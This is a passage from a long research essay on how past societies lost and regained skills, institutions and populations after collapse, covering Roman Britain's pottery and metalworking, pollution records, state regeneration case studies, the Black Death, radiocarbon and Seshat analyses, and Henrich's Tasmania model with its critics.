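Still, a skill can disappear this way without any deaths or destroyed workshops. In profile A, where infrastructure fails but most people live, specialists with customers all over the world could lose them within weeks. An engineer who services the machines that make computer chips would find no buyers for that skill in a village. Unlike the British potters, the engineer would probably have manuals, but nobody would be paying them to practise.

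### Sutton Hoo: treasure and a poor pottery bottle

In the early seventh century, East Anglians buried a ruler at Sutton Hoo, in Suffolk, with silver dishes from the eastern Mediterranean, gold coins from Frankish Gaul and gold jewellery set with garnets. Craftsmen in Britain made the jewellery, which is superb. The grave also held a wheel-made pottery bottle. The use of a wheel means the bottle came from abroad and was probably a luxury. Ward-Perkins points out that in Roman times even a peasant could have owned a similar bottle, and that it would have stood out only for its porous clay and rough finish.

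One king could keep a goldsmith in work, while a wheel potter needed hundreds of ordinary buyers. In Greece the reverse had happened, with luxury workshops closing along with the palaces while village potters carried on. Neither fine crafts nor simple ones are always safer, and a craft's chances seem to depend on whether its customers survive. Sutton Hoo is limited evidence for this, because the burial took place two centuries after Roman rule ended. It shows what kings could pay for by then, but goldsmiths may have had little work in between.

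### Ipswich ware and the return of the wheel

The first mass-produced pottery of Anglo-Saxon England came from Ipswich. In *The Ipswich Ware Project*, Paul Blinkhorn used coins and a few scientific dates to place it between 720 and 850, according to a review by Jervis (2017). *Ipswich ware pottery made for the first time in over 1000 years* (2023), an account of an experiment with a rebuilt kiln, dates it to about 680 to 870.

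Suffolk County Council says the potters built this pottery from coils of clay, finished it on a turntable, cut each pot free with a wire and fired it at about 900°C. Ward-Perkins calls it wheel-turned, but the potters did not throw it on a fast wheel as the Romans had. Fast-wheel throwing returned only in the late ninth century, at places such as Torksey in Lincolnshire. The gap was therefore about 260 to 300 years for the turntable and roughly 450 years for fast-wheel throwing.

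As with the Greek alphabet, the skill may have come back from neighbours who had kept it. Blinkhorn argues that potters from Frisia, on the Dutch coast, took part in the industry, although Jervis considers his interpretation of the decorative stamps outdated. Customers had also returned. Ipswich was a trading town, and merchants probably used the pots as containers, since those found far from the town are larger on average and show fewer traces of cooking.

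The recovery did not last. According to Spoilheap, a website on East Anglian finds, potters in the region returned to making pots by hand in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, possibly because the urban potteries had failed. If that is the reason, the region lost the potter's wheel twice in the same way, the second time without a general collapse.

### How mud and ice record metalworking

Pots and nails show what people owned, while pollution can show roughly how much metal they made. The main ore of lead, galena, also contains a little silver, and Roman smelters heated it to about 1,200°C to get both. Some of the lead escaped as fumes and settled downwind. Where mud, peat or snow builds up year after year, each layer traps the lead that fell as it formed. Researchers cut a column of these layers into slices, measure the metals in each, and use an element that comes mostly from rock, such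 as titanium, to allow for natural dust.

The result is a proxy for relative output. It can't be converted into tons with any confidence, because nobody knows exactly what share of the fumes reached the spot. Some of the apparent mining may also be recycling. *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* points out that melting old metal may pollute about as much as smelting ore.

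### The Aldborough core

Aldborough, in North Yorkshire, was a Roman administrative town beside one of Europe's largest lead-producing regions. Loveluck, Millett and colleagues (2025), in *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700*, took a 5.96 m core from an old river channel 500 m away and measured 56 elements in its upper part. They first compared the layers from 1100 to 1700 with written records, and the rises and falls in lead pollution mostly matched. For example, pollution drops after Henry VIII closed the monasteries in 1536–38, because lead stripped from the buildings flooded the market and made producing new lead unprofitable, a well-documented case of salvage holding back production. Encouraged by the match, the team also interpreted older layers that can't be checked against documents.

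In those layers, iron dips slightly in the early to mid-fifth century and then rises until the middle of the sixth. Lead starts low, dips a little and rises slightly from the mid-fifth century. Both fall sharply in the later sixth century, perhaps because of the plague that had reached eastern England by then, and iron recovers in the early seventh. By around 900, iron pollution was more than double its later medieval level. Loveluck and colleagues conclude that "islands" of metal producers survived the end of Roman rule and reject Fleming's account of total economic collapse. *Antiquity*'s press statement, *Britain's economy did not collapse after the Romans left* (2025), goes further and says the findings "prove" there was no total collapse.

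The pollution records don't prove this, mainly because their dating is weak before about 1100. The team's age model uses four radiocarbon dates and two luminescence dates, which show when sunlight last reached the sediment. It leaves out results that didn't fit. One excluded result came from a depth of 1.02 m, almost exactly where the model puts the critical sixth-century layers, and it widens the margin of error for everything from 345 to 1100. The team therefore trusts only trends lasting several decades in this part of the core.

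Also, only about nine centimetres of mud cover the period from the mid-fourth to the early or mid-sixth century, and the team sampled it in two-centimetre units. Pollen gives a rough check on the model's dates, and the team considers it consistent with them. But the pollen change that the team equates with the end of the Roman period, around 400, lies about 1 m deep, which the model places in the sixth century. The pollen samples are eight to ten centimetres apart, so this mismatch may mean nothing. If the true dates are about 150 years older than the model's, however, the sharp fall that the team connects with plague would mark the end of Roman rule, and most of the disagreement with Fleming would disappear.

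Even if the dates are right, the metal record starts too late to show how far output had already fallen. The University of Cambridge's *Britain's economy boomed after Romans, Aldborough study reveals* says that production was low in the fourth and early fifth centuries, whereas Fleming's figure of 2,200 tons of iron a year is for the second and third. If the industry had shrunk by nine-tenths before 345 and then held steady, this core would show only the steady output.

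The fifth-century iron is ambiguous too. The team considers it typical of smelting centres for iron and arsenic to rise and fall together, but at Aldborough they do so only from the sixth century. Before then, smiths reheating Roman scrap could account for some of the iron, as Fleming would expect. The accompanying silver, copper and zinc do suggest that somebody was still smelting lead ore on a small scale. In Chemistry World, the Oxford archaeologist Jane Kershaw says that ironworking is a specialist skill, and that people could evidently keep it up without Roman infrastructure. Her conclusion is reasonable for the sixth century but more doubtful for the fifth.

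### Lead in Greenland ice

Aldborough is one town, but Greenland snow collected lead from much of western Europe. *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice* (McConnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) is based on 423 m of ice, with about twelve readings for each Roman year, dated to within a year or two by counting annual layers. Lead emissions were highest in the first and second centuries AD, at nearly four times their level in the last decades of the Roman Republic. They fell sharply from 165, when the Antonine plague struck, and stayed low for more than 500 years. The first major recovery came around 750, with mining at Melle in France and around Wirksworth in Derbyshire.

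Earlier researchers had only 18 ice samples for the same nineteen centuries, and those seemed to show that the Republic had produced more lead than the Empire. The continuous record showed the opposite, which is another reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from a few samples of fifth-century sediment.

The recovery around 750 is close to Ward-Perkins's date for the revival of southern Britain, but the decline began nearly 250 years before Roman Britain ended. Greenland's lead was at its lowest between 235 and 284, when rival generals were fighting over the empire, but the empire survived. Fitzpatrick-Matthews and Fleming describe British potteries turning out huge quantities and small coins spreading everywhere in the late third and early fourth centuries, while Greenland's lead was still low.

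This is partly because smelters were mostly after silver. By the late third century, the government had cut the silver in its main coin to under 4%, so it needed much less. Lead in Greenland ice is therefore a good guide to silver mining, but to general prosperity only while the economy runs on silver. Geography also distorts the record. In the team's weather model, fumes from some German mines registered up to five times as strongly in Greenland as fumes from southern Spain.

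Peat bogs show a similar pattern in less detail. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* (Delile, Dendievel and colleagues, 2026) compares lead from 19 European peat records with about 7,000 ore samples. Its index of mining pollution peaks between 50 BC and AD 250, declines in the late Roman period and early Middle Ages, and rises again after 1000. In one French bog, though, the index was higher in the early Middle Ages than under Rome. A single district can evidently differ from the continental trend, as Aldborough may have done.

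### Do the records really conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different places and different things.

| Record | Where | What it follows | Decline | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel-made pottery | Most of Britain | A household good and the skill behind it | About 400–420 | Turntable about 680–720, fast wheel late ninth century |
| Iron objects and slag | Mainly the lowlands | Goods in use and smelting sites | From the late fourth century | More smelting in the 600s, commercial scale by the mid-700s |
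| Aldborough core | One northern town | Relative output of iron and lead | Later sixth century | Early seventh century for iron |
| Greenland ice | Much of western Europe | Lead and silver smelting | From 165 | About 750 |

Most of the evidence for collapse comes from the south and east, where people had depended heavily on large potteries and town markets. Aldborough had ore nearby, and its smiths made iron, which every farmer and warlord needed. It could have kept producing iron while families in Kent pegged their furniture together because they had no nails. The core also holds no record of tanning, gardening or pottery. A region can keep up its output of one basic material while it loses many other skills, and measurements of the metal alone would not show that loss.

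The remaining disagreement is about iron smelting. Fleming describes a steep decline across Britain by about 400, but Loveluck and colleagues find almost no decline at Aldborough. Better dates for the layers from before about 1100 would help, as would cores from other ironworking districts. For now, the case for severe loss is stronger, because it rests on many sites and several crafts. Potsherds hardly decay, so decay is unlikely to explain the absence of wheel-made pottery. A shortage of sites is weaker evidence that the population fell, since wooden villages are harder to find, as Devereaux notes in ACOUP's *Rome*.

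Recovery dates depend on the measure too. Iron smelting was growing again in the 600s and thriving by 1000, but *Scavenging Iron from the Ruins of Roman Britain* guesses that Britain did not match Roman metal output until the late 1600s at the earliest. If that is roughly right, smelting became a regular trade again about a thousand years before it regained its old scale.

### Why the western Mediterranean kept more

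Around the western Mediterranean, some trading towns, coinage and regional industries lasted through the centuries after Rome. Ward-Perkins warns against concluding that the fall there was smaller. Italy started from a much higher level than Britain, so it could fall as far and still end up with more. Parts of Italy also did badly by his other test, a comparison with the pre-Roman past. The Etruscans and the Greek colonists left far more evidence of trade and skilled industry than Italians did in the centuries after the empire.

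He also observes that complex trade in Britain had grown up largely under Roman power, while in much of the Mediterranean it was far older. An economy that didn't owe its existence to the Roman state might be expected to outlive it more easily. Northern Gaul doesn't fit this idea well, because its complex economy was also about as old as Roman rule. Yet Esmonde Cleary sees nothing comparable to Britain's collapse across most of the other side of the Channel, where more of the introduced garden plants survived. Loveluck and colleagues cite ironworkers in the Ardennes who carried on from the first century to the sixth and beyond. Gaul did have a succession of kingdoms that kept some Roman institutions, and a Church that survived, and both needed craftsmen.

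## Comparing many collapses: which institutions returned, and how fast populations recovered

Greece and Britain were each unusual in ways that could mislead anyone generalising from them, so researchers have also compared many collapses. Some compare detailed case studies to see which governments and other institutions returned. Others pool radiocarbon dates or historians' scores from many regions to estimate how long populations declined or how long states took to grow. Ronald Faulseit's introduction to *Beyond Collapse* (2015) treats the two approaches as complementary, because common trends are visible over large areas and long periods, while close study shows how much societies differed.

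### States rebuilt from a template

*After Collapse* (Nichols and Schwartz, 2006) is the first book-length collection of case studies on regeneration and includes Bennet Bronson's chapter on template and stimulus regeneration. People rebuilding a state from a template know how the old one ranked its officials and taxed its provinces. Those with only a stimulus, such as ruined walls, know that someone once raised the money to build them, but have to work out for themselves how to do it.

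China, the usual example of a template, lost central rule after the Han dynasty fell in AD 220, and rival states held most of the country until 589. The script, the classic texts and the training of officials continued. Norman Yoffee's *Notes on Regeneration* (2006), the book's closing chapter, largely credits the Confucian literati, scholars who staffed the government but kept some independence from it. When a dynasty fell, they still had their model of government and could offer it to the next ruler.

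The template was less ancient than Chinese tradition suggests. Erlitou, Zhengzhou and Anyang, the cities that dominated northern China at various times between about 1900 and 1046 BC, rose and fell before it existed. Han historians later fitted early rulers into an unbroken series of dynasties. Yoffee writes that regeneration "has to be engineered", and he doesn't count the rise of one early city after another as regeneration of this kind, because there was no agreed template to rebuild from.

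Egypt's Old Kingdom, whose kings built the great pyramids, broke up around 2200 BC, and central rule lapsed for roughly 150 years. Writing, worship of the main gods and provincial government continued. Yoffee summarises a chapter by Ellen Morris that describes low Nile floods, famine and political chaos. The chapter also describes more social mobility, with people who held no office building rich tombs. Kings from Thebes then reunited the country and revived the centralised state, though the disunity had changed how they justified their rule.

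China and Egypt both still had people who could read the old records and who expected to serve a king. That probably explains why they restored so much, although we can't tell from two cases whether the records or the expectations mattered more.

### Other outcomes in the Andes and the Maya cities

The Andes are a test of how far a template depends on writing, because states there had no script and kept records on knotted cords. Two of them, Wari and Tiwanaku, collapsed around AD 1000. Their central governments and colonies disappeared, but farming, herding and local leadership continued. Yoffee compares three chapters on what followed, and the outcomes they describe have little in common.

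At La Tiza, in the Nasca region of Peru, people gathered into a local centre where ritual leaders held much of the power. Around Cuzco, the Inca eventually built a far larger empire than Wari or Tiwanaku. Gordon McEwan argues that they combined old methods of governing with invented traditions that justified conquest, which puts them somewhere between template and stimulus regeneration. No state returned in the Moquegua valley, in southern Peru, even though local nobles had gained administrative experience as middle-ranking officials under the colonisers. According to Kenny Sims, commoners and lesser elites resisted central authority and rejected the symbols of the old states.

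Moquegua's recovery is hard to judge by whether a state came back, because although some of its people knew how to run one, many of their neighbours didn't want one.

The Maya are harder to classify. In the southern lowlands, people gradually left the great cities of the Petén in the ninth and tenth centuries, and only squatters lived there afterwards. Rule by divine kings ended, as did the carving of monuments dated in the Long Count, a calendar that counted days from a fixed starting point. The last known example dates from 909. But Maya writing, trade and city life continued until after the Spanish arrived in the 1500s, as Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, points out in an essay for Aeon. Middleton describes a news bulletin that wrongly presented the Maya as having ended when a moderate drought struck and the rainforest overgrew their cities.

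Cities in Yucatan grew while the south emptied. Their builders mixed Classic symbols with beliefs from central Mexico, and their economy relied more on markets and less on state-sponsored rituals. The builders could presumably have learned a good deal about the Classic kingdoms, but they didn't copy them. Yoffee concludes that the ideology supporting those kingdoms had collapsed along with them. The Maya therefore regained large cities but not the earlier form of government, much as the Greeks regained writing without the palaces.

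### Why Assyria never came back

Assyria survived the crisis around 1200 BC and later built the largest empire of its time, but between 616 and 610 BC its enemies sacked its main cities, and no Assyrian state replaced the empire. By Bronson's reasoning, Assyria was a good candidate for template regeneration, because it had an enormous written record and new states had always followed the many earlier collapses in Mesopotamia.

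Yoffee blames the policies that had made Assyria strong. Its kings had taken power from local nobles and their councils and given it to generals and bureaucrats. They had also deported conquered peoples across the empire, so that much of the rural population was no longer Assyrian. Once the king and army had gone, the people left in charge locally had no particular reason to restore an Assyrian state.

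Babylonia's end was gentler. Cyrus of Persia conquered it in 539 BC, and the Persian kings repaired its temples and respected its customs. Babylonians accepted them as rightful rulers and had no need to rebuild a state of their own. Over the following centuries, people gave up the old Mesopotamian gods and languages.

If Yoffee is right, a state may be harder to rebuild when its centre has absorbed or removed everyone else who could lead. The idea fits China, where the literati outlasted each dynasty, but Yoffee developed it already knowing the outcomes. Steven Rosen's review of *After Collapse* suggests a better test would be to compare societies that regenerated with others that never did. He proposes the Mississippian towns of eastern North America for the second group, but notes that Europeans may have interrupted their recovery. Rosen also doubts that regeneration needs its own theory,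 because new states often form under the influence of older ones, and he thinks rebuilding after a collapse may be a special case of that.

### The Church outlived the Roman state

Western Europe had a far better documented template than the Andes did, but didn't rebuild its empire. The western Roman government ended in the fifth century, and its tax system and paid army disappeared then or over the next few generations. The Church survived in Italy, Gaul and Spain. Bishops lived in the old Roman cities, wrote in Latin and met in councils. They had their own income from land and gifts, so the end of the state didn't ruin them as it ruined British potters. They also needed priests who could read, so they had a reason to keep teaching.

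The Church helped to bring back some of what Britain had lost. The Church itself had largely disappeared from the eastern lowlands along with the towns, until missionaries from Rome reintroduced it in Kent in 597. Within a few years Kent's king, Æthelberht, had issued a written law code. In the 670s the abbot Benedict Biscop brought masons from Gaul to build a stone church at Wearmouth, in north-east England, and then sent for glassmakers. The monk Bede, who grew up in that monastery, wrote that Britain had no such glassmakers and that the newcomers taught their craft to the English. Biscop was able to find these craftsmen because he travelled widely on Church business and knew where people still had the skills.

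When the pope crowned Charlemagne emperor in 800, the title came back without the Roman tax system or standing army. Educated clergy could have read about both. But by then kings rewarded their followers with land, and landowners had little to gain from a heavy tax on it. Having documents and people who could read them was apparently not enough to revive an institution that powerful people could do without.

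### The Black Death: mass death with institutions intact

The Black Death killed enormous numbers of people, mostly between 1347 and 1351, but institutions kept working. In 1349, with plague still spreading, the English government ordered labourers to accept their pre-plague wages. Parliament strengthened the order in 1351, and royal justices later fined thousands of workers for breaking it, which they could not have done without courts and clerks. England and France also resumed their war.

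Some projects never resumed after the plague. Siena gave up a vast extension to its cathedral, and the unfinished walls still stand. But it is hard to name a European craft that disappeared, and about a century after the plague Johannes Gutenberg was printing books in Mainz.

The number of practitioners probably explains much of this. Europe had masons, smiths and notaries in hundreds of towns, so plenty remained to train apprentices even after half of them died. Pylos had only a few dozen people who could write Linear B, all working for one employer. A modern pandemic would therefore threaten skills shared by a few hundred people more than common trades, even if it killed the same proportion of each group.

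England's population took much longer to recover than its courts, which were barely disrupted. The population probably didn't return to its earlier size until the seventeenth century, partly because plague kept coming back.

### Using radiocarbon dates to measure recovery

Medieval tax lists and parish records give historians some idea of population, but most past societies left no such records. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) uses radiocarbon dates to estimate population changes instead. Living things absorb radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so laboratories can date old charcoal, seeds and bones. A larger population lights more fires and throws away more bones, so archaeologists infer that a period with many dated samples had many people.

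The team collected dates from 16 published studies of regions from Arctic Norway to South Africa, covering 30,000 years. Each date is a range of possible years, and the team added up the ranges to produce a curve of human activity for each region. They combined dates from the same site that fell within 50 years of one another, so that a few heavily studied sites wouldn't dominate. They then fitted a model of steady exponential growth to each region and simulated 1,000 sets of dates from it. They recorded a downturn wherever the real curve fell below the model's 90% range.

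They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years, and 29 lasted more than 500 years. Activity fell by more than half in only about a third of the 154.

The 98-year figure includes both decline and recovery, so it isn't a typical recovery time. On average, the decline took up a little over half of a downturn. By the team's count, 86% of downturns also ended with activity still below its starting level, often because another downturn soon followed.

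The researchers scored how much of its loss each population had regained when the downturn ended. If *L* is the loss at the lowest point and *G* is the gap that remains at the end, the score is

2*L* / (*L* + *G*) − 1

A population that falls from 100 to 60 and climbs back to 90 has lost 40 and remains 10 short, so it scores 0.6. A full recovery scores 1, and no recovery scores 0. The median was 0.64, so a typical population had regained nearly four-fifths of its loss.

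Florian Jehn's *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024), a post on the blog Existential Crunch, uses these results to forecast recovery times. It reports that most declines took 100 to 500 years to recover from, but in the study only 31% of downturns lasted that long, and few ended in a full recovery.

### Did frequent downturns make populations more resilient?

The study's main finding is that populations with more frequent downturns fell less far and regained more of what they lost. Riris and colleagues speculate that people learned from each crisis, improved how they used the land and strengthened their ties with neighbours. If they are right, this would be bad news for modern societies, most of which have no recent experience of rebuilding after a collapse.

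The way the team measured frequency weakens the finding. The researchers divided the number of downturns a region had suffered so far by the length of the current one. A region's third downturn therefore has a frequency of 60 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 6 if it lasted 500. Frequency would ordinarily mean the number of downturns in a region divided by the years its record covers, which gives 1.7 per thousand years for the Cape region of South Africa and 0.75 for Korea.

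Brief downturns therefore count as frequent ones. A brief downturn is also likely to be shallow, and it leaves a population little time to move far from its starting size. This could explain some or all of the correlation, even if people learned nothing from the downturns. A reanalysis using the ordinary definition of frequency would help settle the question.

The recovery score also counts only the size of the final gap, so a population that ends 10% above its old level scores the same as one that ends 10% below. A population can end a downturn above its old level because the growth model sometimes predicts even more growth. In central China, Korea and the Caribbean, 11 downturns received negative scores after activity had risen well past its starting level. Riris and colleagues acknowledge that populations in these regions recovered faster than normal, although their scores were among the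 lowest.

Radiocarbon dates are a noisy proxy for population. The curve used to convert laboratory measurements into calendar years has bumps that can create false peaks and dips. Archaeologists also choose what to date, and they use radiocarbon less for periods with coins or inscriptions. A disaster that killed many people within five years would appear in the results as a decline spread across decades.

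The causes of the downturns are also uncertain. The team found no clear cause for 65 of the 154 and attributed 48 to the environment, most often drought. *Bucking the trend* (Plunkett and Swindles, 2022) warns against linking social change to climate just because the dates seem to match. It studies a remote upland site in the north of Ireland where people stayed through the climate swings of the last thousand years, although it seems like a place they would have abandoned.

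The researchers also left out studies that reported no downturn, so their sample can't show how often populations avoided one. Places that people left for good may attract fewer studies. Above all, the curves follow total human activity. If villagers stopped making wheel-thrown pots but went on lighting fires, the number of dates would stay the same.

### How long complex societies took to grow

The other large comparison tracks political and economic complexity, which is closer to what a collapse destroys. It uses the Seshat databank, in which researchers record features of past societies century by century. An earlier analysis had combined nine groups of these features, including population, layers of administration, money and the use of writing, into a single score. The features tend to rise and fall together, so the score captures 77% of the variation among them.

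*The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution* (Wand and Hoyer, 2024) looked for a typical growth rate in these scores. Complex states appeared in Egypt thousands of years earlier than in many other places, so Wand and Hoyer lined up the regions by the century in which each first crossed the same threshold, then fitted one S-shaped curve to all 23 regional series. The curve starts on a low plateau, climbs for about 2,500 years, and levels off near the highest complexity that societies reached before industrialization.

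The 2,500-year figure depends on where the climb begins and ends. With less strict definitions of the two plateaus, it rises to about 4,000 years. When Wand and Hoyer timed each region directly instead of using the fitted curve, the average was 2,200 years. Their first preprint, from December 2022, gave about 800 years, using 18 regions and only the stretches without a sharp break between one state and the next. They revised it twice in 2023 before publication. They reasonably describe the 2,500 years as a guideline and an order of magnitude.

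Cumming and Peterson (2017), in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, recommend defining collapse by numerical thresholds so that researchers can compare cases on the same terms. Thresholds make a study easier to check, but Wand and Hoyer's results show how much an answer can change with the threshold, so a study should report results for several thresholds.

The curve also looks more regular than history was. Lining up the regions at a shared threshold makes their values match at that point. The curve predicted randomly chosen scores with an accuracy of 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Its accuracy fell to 0.30 when predicting roughly the last thousand years of each series from the earlier part. In the same databank, Turchin and Gavrilets (2021), in *Tempo and mode in cultural macroevolution*, see long periods of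 little change with rapid change between them. Averaging sudden jumps that happened at different times can easily produce a smooth slope.

Seshat's 100-year steps also hide rapid change. Charles Perreault's *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012) measured changes in objects such as pots and daggers, and found that the longer the interval between two measurements, the slower the change appears. A state that fell and recovered within 80 years might not show up in Seshat's scores.

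Wand and Hoyer had to drop 12 regions that never crossed the threshold, including every one in Australia and Oceania. They suggest that these societies might have followed the same path with more time. That may be true, but the 2,500-year figure describes only places where complexity did grow, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that complexity will grow.

The researchers measured how long societies took to become complex in the first place, which is the study's most important limitation as evidence about recovery. The 2,500 years includes crises in every region, in which complexity fell sharply and later rose again. Egypt recovered from the end of the Old Kingdom in about 150 years because Egyptians still had writing, officials and irrigated fields. Survivors of an AI catastrophe would also start with far more than the first farmers had. But the highest plateau in the data is a pre-industrial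 empire, so the study can't show how long it would take to get from there back to electricity.

### Did collapse sometimes make life better?

Growth counts as success in both datasets, although people living under an ancient state may have welcomed its collapse. Kemp develops this idea in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), arguing that self-serving elites captured many of the states that later collapsed, and that the resulting inequality helped bring them down. If rulers took more from farmers than they gave back, the farmers could have been better off after the collapse.

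Kemp writes in his Aeon essay that ordinary Egyptians had richer tombs after the Old Kingdom, which contradicts the boasts of Ankhtifi, a governor who claimed to have rescued people so hungry that they ate their children. Drawing on the political scientist James Scott, Kemp also writes that the end of the state in Sumer, in southern Mesopotamia, around 2000 BC freed peasants from taxes, forced labour and crowded cities full of disease. He adds that skeletons of hunter-gatherers from the period point to a healthier and more varied life.

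The tombs are decent evidence of wealth, but they don't measure health. Although the skeletons do, they belonged to hunter-gatherers, so they can't show whether Sumerian farmers became healthier when their state fell. Better evidence would compare the same population before and after a collapse. Average adult height seems to have increased in much of Europe in the fifth and sixth centuries, after western Roman rule ended. Height partly reflects how well children eat, and a smaller population would have had more land per person for cattle. But migration from the north, where people were already taller, could account for some of the increase.

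Sapiens' *How Vulnerable Are We to Collapse?* describes the Mimbres people of New Mexico, who left their large villages around 1150 during a drought, moved into small hamlets and stopped making their famous painted pottery. Their skeletons show little sign of disease, hunger or violence. At Mesa Verde, in Colorado, by contrast, drought in the late 1200s brought starvation and war. Attackers killed at least 41 people in one village, Castle Rock Pueblo. The region had about 30,000 people at its peak, and an estimated 15,000 survivors left for the Rio Grande valley.

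Only people who survived a collapse could do well after it. English labourers earned better wages after the Black Death because so many other labourers had died. Kemp himself reports that death rates rose by 10% to 15% during the Maya collapse. We can't simply weigh the improvement in the average survivor's life against those deaths, and we can learn little from burials about how people at the time would have judged the trade-off.

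Kemp doesn't expect a modern collapse to be a relief. A Sumerian farmer who escaped the tax collector could still grow barley, whereas most people in rich countries depend on the systems that would fail. He adds that collapsing states now leave dangerous weapons behind. The Soviet Union had 39,000 nuclear warheads when it fell, and not all of its nuclear material has stayed under control. He also cites the New York blackout of July 1977, when police arrested 4,500 looters, and points out that hardly anyone would have noticed a loss of electricity in 1877. The looting is weaker evidence than the comparison with 1877, because New York was in a financial crisis in 1977 and stayed fairly calm during the blackouts of 1965 and 2003.

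The Hohokam of southern Arizona may be the closest ancient parallel. They dug large canals that watered enough desert to feed tens of thousands of people. The archaeologist Michelle Hegmon thinks they became so dependent on the canals that, when the system failed some time after 1400, they had no other way to support so many people in one place. By 1540 the large canal system was out of use and far fewer people lived in the area, in scattered settlements. Other specialists have different explanations, including low birth rates, and the construction of modern Phoenix has destroyed much of the evidence. If Hegmon is right, the Hohokam suffered something like profile A, with their infrastructure failing first and their population falling soon after.

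## Models and experiments on how skills are lost

The loss of Linear B and the survival of European crafts after the Black Death suggest that a skill is safer when more people practise it, but it is hard to tell from history how many are enough. Excavators rarely know how many potters a region had, and a fall in their numbers usually coincided with war, hunger or the loss of customers. Some researchers have therefore built mathematical models of how people learn from one another, and others have tested parts of the idea in experiments where students used string and paper planes.

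### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagines *N* people learning a craft such as making nets. All of them try to copy the best net-maker they know. Most fall short, because they miss or misremember some of what the expert does. A few do better, thanks to a lucky mistake or an experiment that works, and the best of these becomes the person whom the next generation copies. Henrich, an anthropologist, gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next as

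−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here α (alpha) is how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, so it is large for crafts that are hard to copy. β (beta) measures how widely the learners' results vary. *N* is the effective population, and ln *N* is its natural logarithm. The constant 0.577 comes from the lopsided bell curve Henrich chose for the learners' results.

The formula weighs a loss against a gain. Copying costs the typical learner α. But the best of *N* people is better than the average by β times ln *N*, so a larger group has a better expert to copy. The 0.577β comes from the few lucky learners, who pull the average above the typical result. Skill holds steady when gain and loss are equal, which happens at a critical population of

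*N*\* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

A craft needs about 616 learners if α is seven times β, about 1,670 if it is eight times β, and about 4,550 if it is nine times β. With fewer learners, each generation is on average a little less skilled than the last. The same fall in population can therefore erode one craft and spare another. If a population shrank from 4,000 learners to 1,000, it would start to lose a skill with a ratio of eight but would keep improving at one with a ratio of seven.

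Because *N* enters only through its logarithm, a large craft can lose many learners before it declines. A craft that needs 4,550 learners and has 100,000 could lose nine-tenths of them and still improve, though more slowly. It would begin to decline only if it then lost more than half of those who remained.

These numbers are only illustrative, because Henrich had no measurements for any real craft. He hoped that archaeologists would estimate α and β by experiment. In the equation, skill below the threshold also falls by the same amount every generation without end, so Henrich has to assume that people eventually settle for a simpler tool that is easier to copy.

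### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania. People walked to the island from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

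Some of the difference seems to come from loss. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, but only one for every 15 in layers 3,000 years younger. Bone tools and fish bones then disappeared across the island. Early European visitors wrote that the idea of eating fish disgusted Tasmanians. Meanwhile, their stone tools became smaller and finer. Henrich's model is consistent with both trends, because isolation would damage the hardest skills first while easier ones kept improving.

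About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich leaves out children and assumes men and women learned different crafts, which gives an effective population of about 1,000, or 800 without older adults. So even in a society with few specialists, the effective population may be a quarter of the total or less.

Henrich argues that a lack of need doesn't explain why Tasmanians had no nets or warm clothes. He compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place and also ate seals, birds and shellfish. The Fuegians had bows, barbed spears, seal nets and good canoes, and they made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Their population was at least twice as large, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north. Henrich also points to the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands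 off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging societies, the Tiwi tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest equipment for getting food. Both comparisons fit the model, although they are better evidence for the effect of isolation than for any particular threshold.

### The critics

Dwight Read, another anthropologist, disagrees that the Tasmanians were worse off. He argues in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that their tools were good enough for the work they did. In his view, people usually drop a skill because they have changed how they get food or adopted a different technology, not because they have run out of experts to copy. Henrich responded, and a further reply, *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, accepts the mathematics but rejects an assumption made in applying it to hunter-gatherers' tools.

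In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) question whether Tasmanians lost any difficult skills. They count bone points as the only artefact that Tasmanians definitely stopped making. People made these by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Afterwards Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and made bark canoes, all of which are harder. If the model were right, Tasmanians should have lost the harder skills first.

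This is a serious problem for Henrich's example. He can't rely on fishing to solve it, because he accepts that the old fish bones might have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. He suggests that people used some of the bone tools to make cold-weather clothing, so a simple point could be the only surviving evidence of a more demanding craft. But hides rot, and nobody has found the clothes. Vaesen and colleagues also disagree with Henrich about the canoes, which they describe as seaworthy and he describes as crude rafts that women sometimes towed by swimming alongside.

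Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the best practitioner. They think studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people copied only a parent, or did whatever most others did, population size had no consistent effect on skill. They add that a group that has lost its best teachers could practise more, and might not give up a difficult technique that had become less productive. Villagers whose nets now caught 90 fish a day instead of 100 might well keep using nets, especially if there were fewer people to feed.

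Their third line of evidence is a count of eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools or culture, and both looked at people who farmed or otherwise produced food. One of them, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found that the larger of 40 farming and herding societies had richer and more complex toolkits. Among hunter-gatherers, according to *Expanding the causal menu*, the risk of food shortages predicts the complexity of tools better than population density does. Larger farming societies also tend to have more full-time craft specialists, which alone could make their tools more complex.

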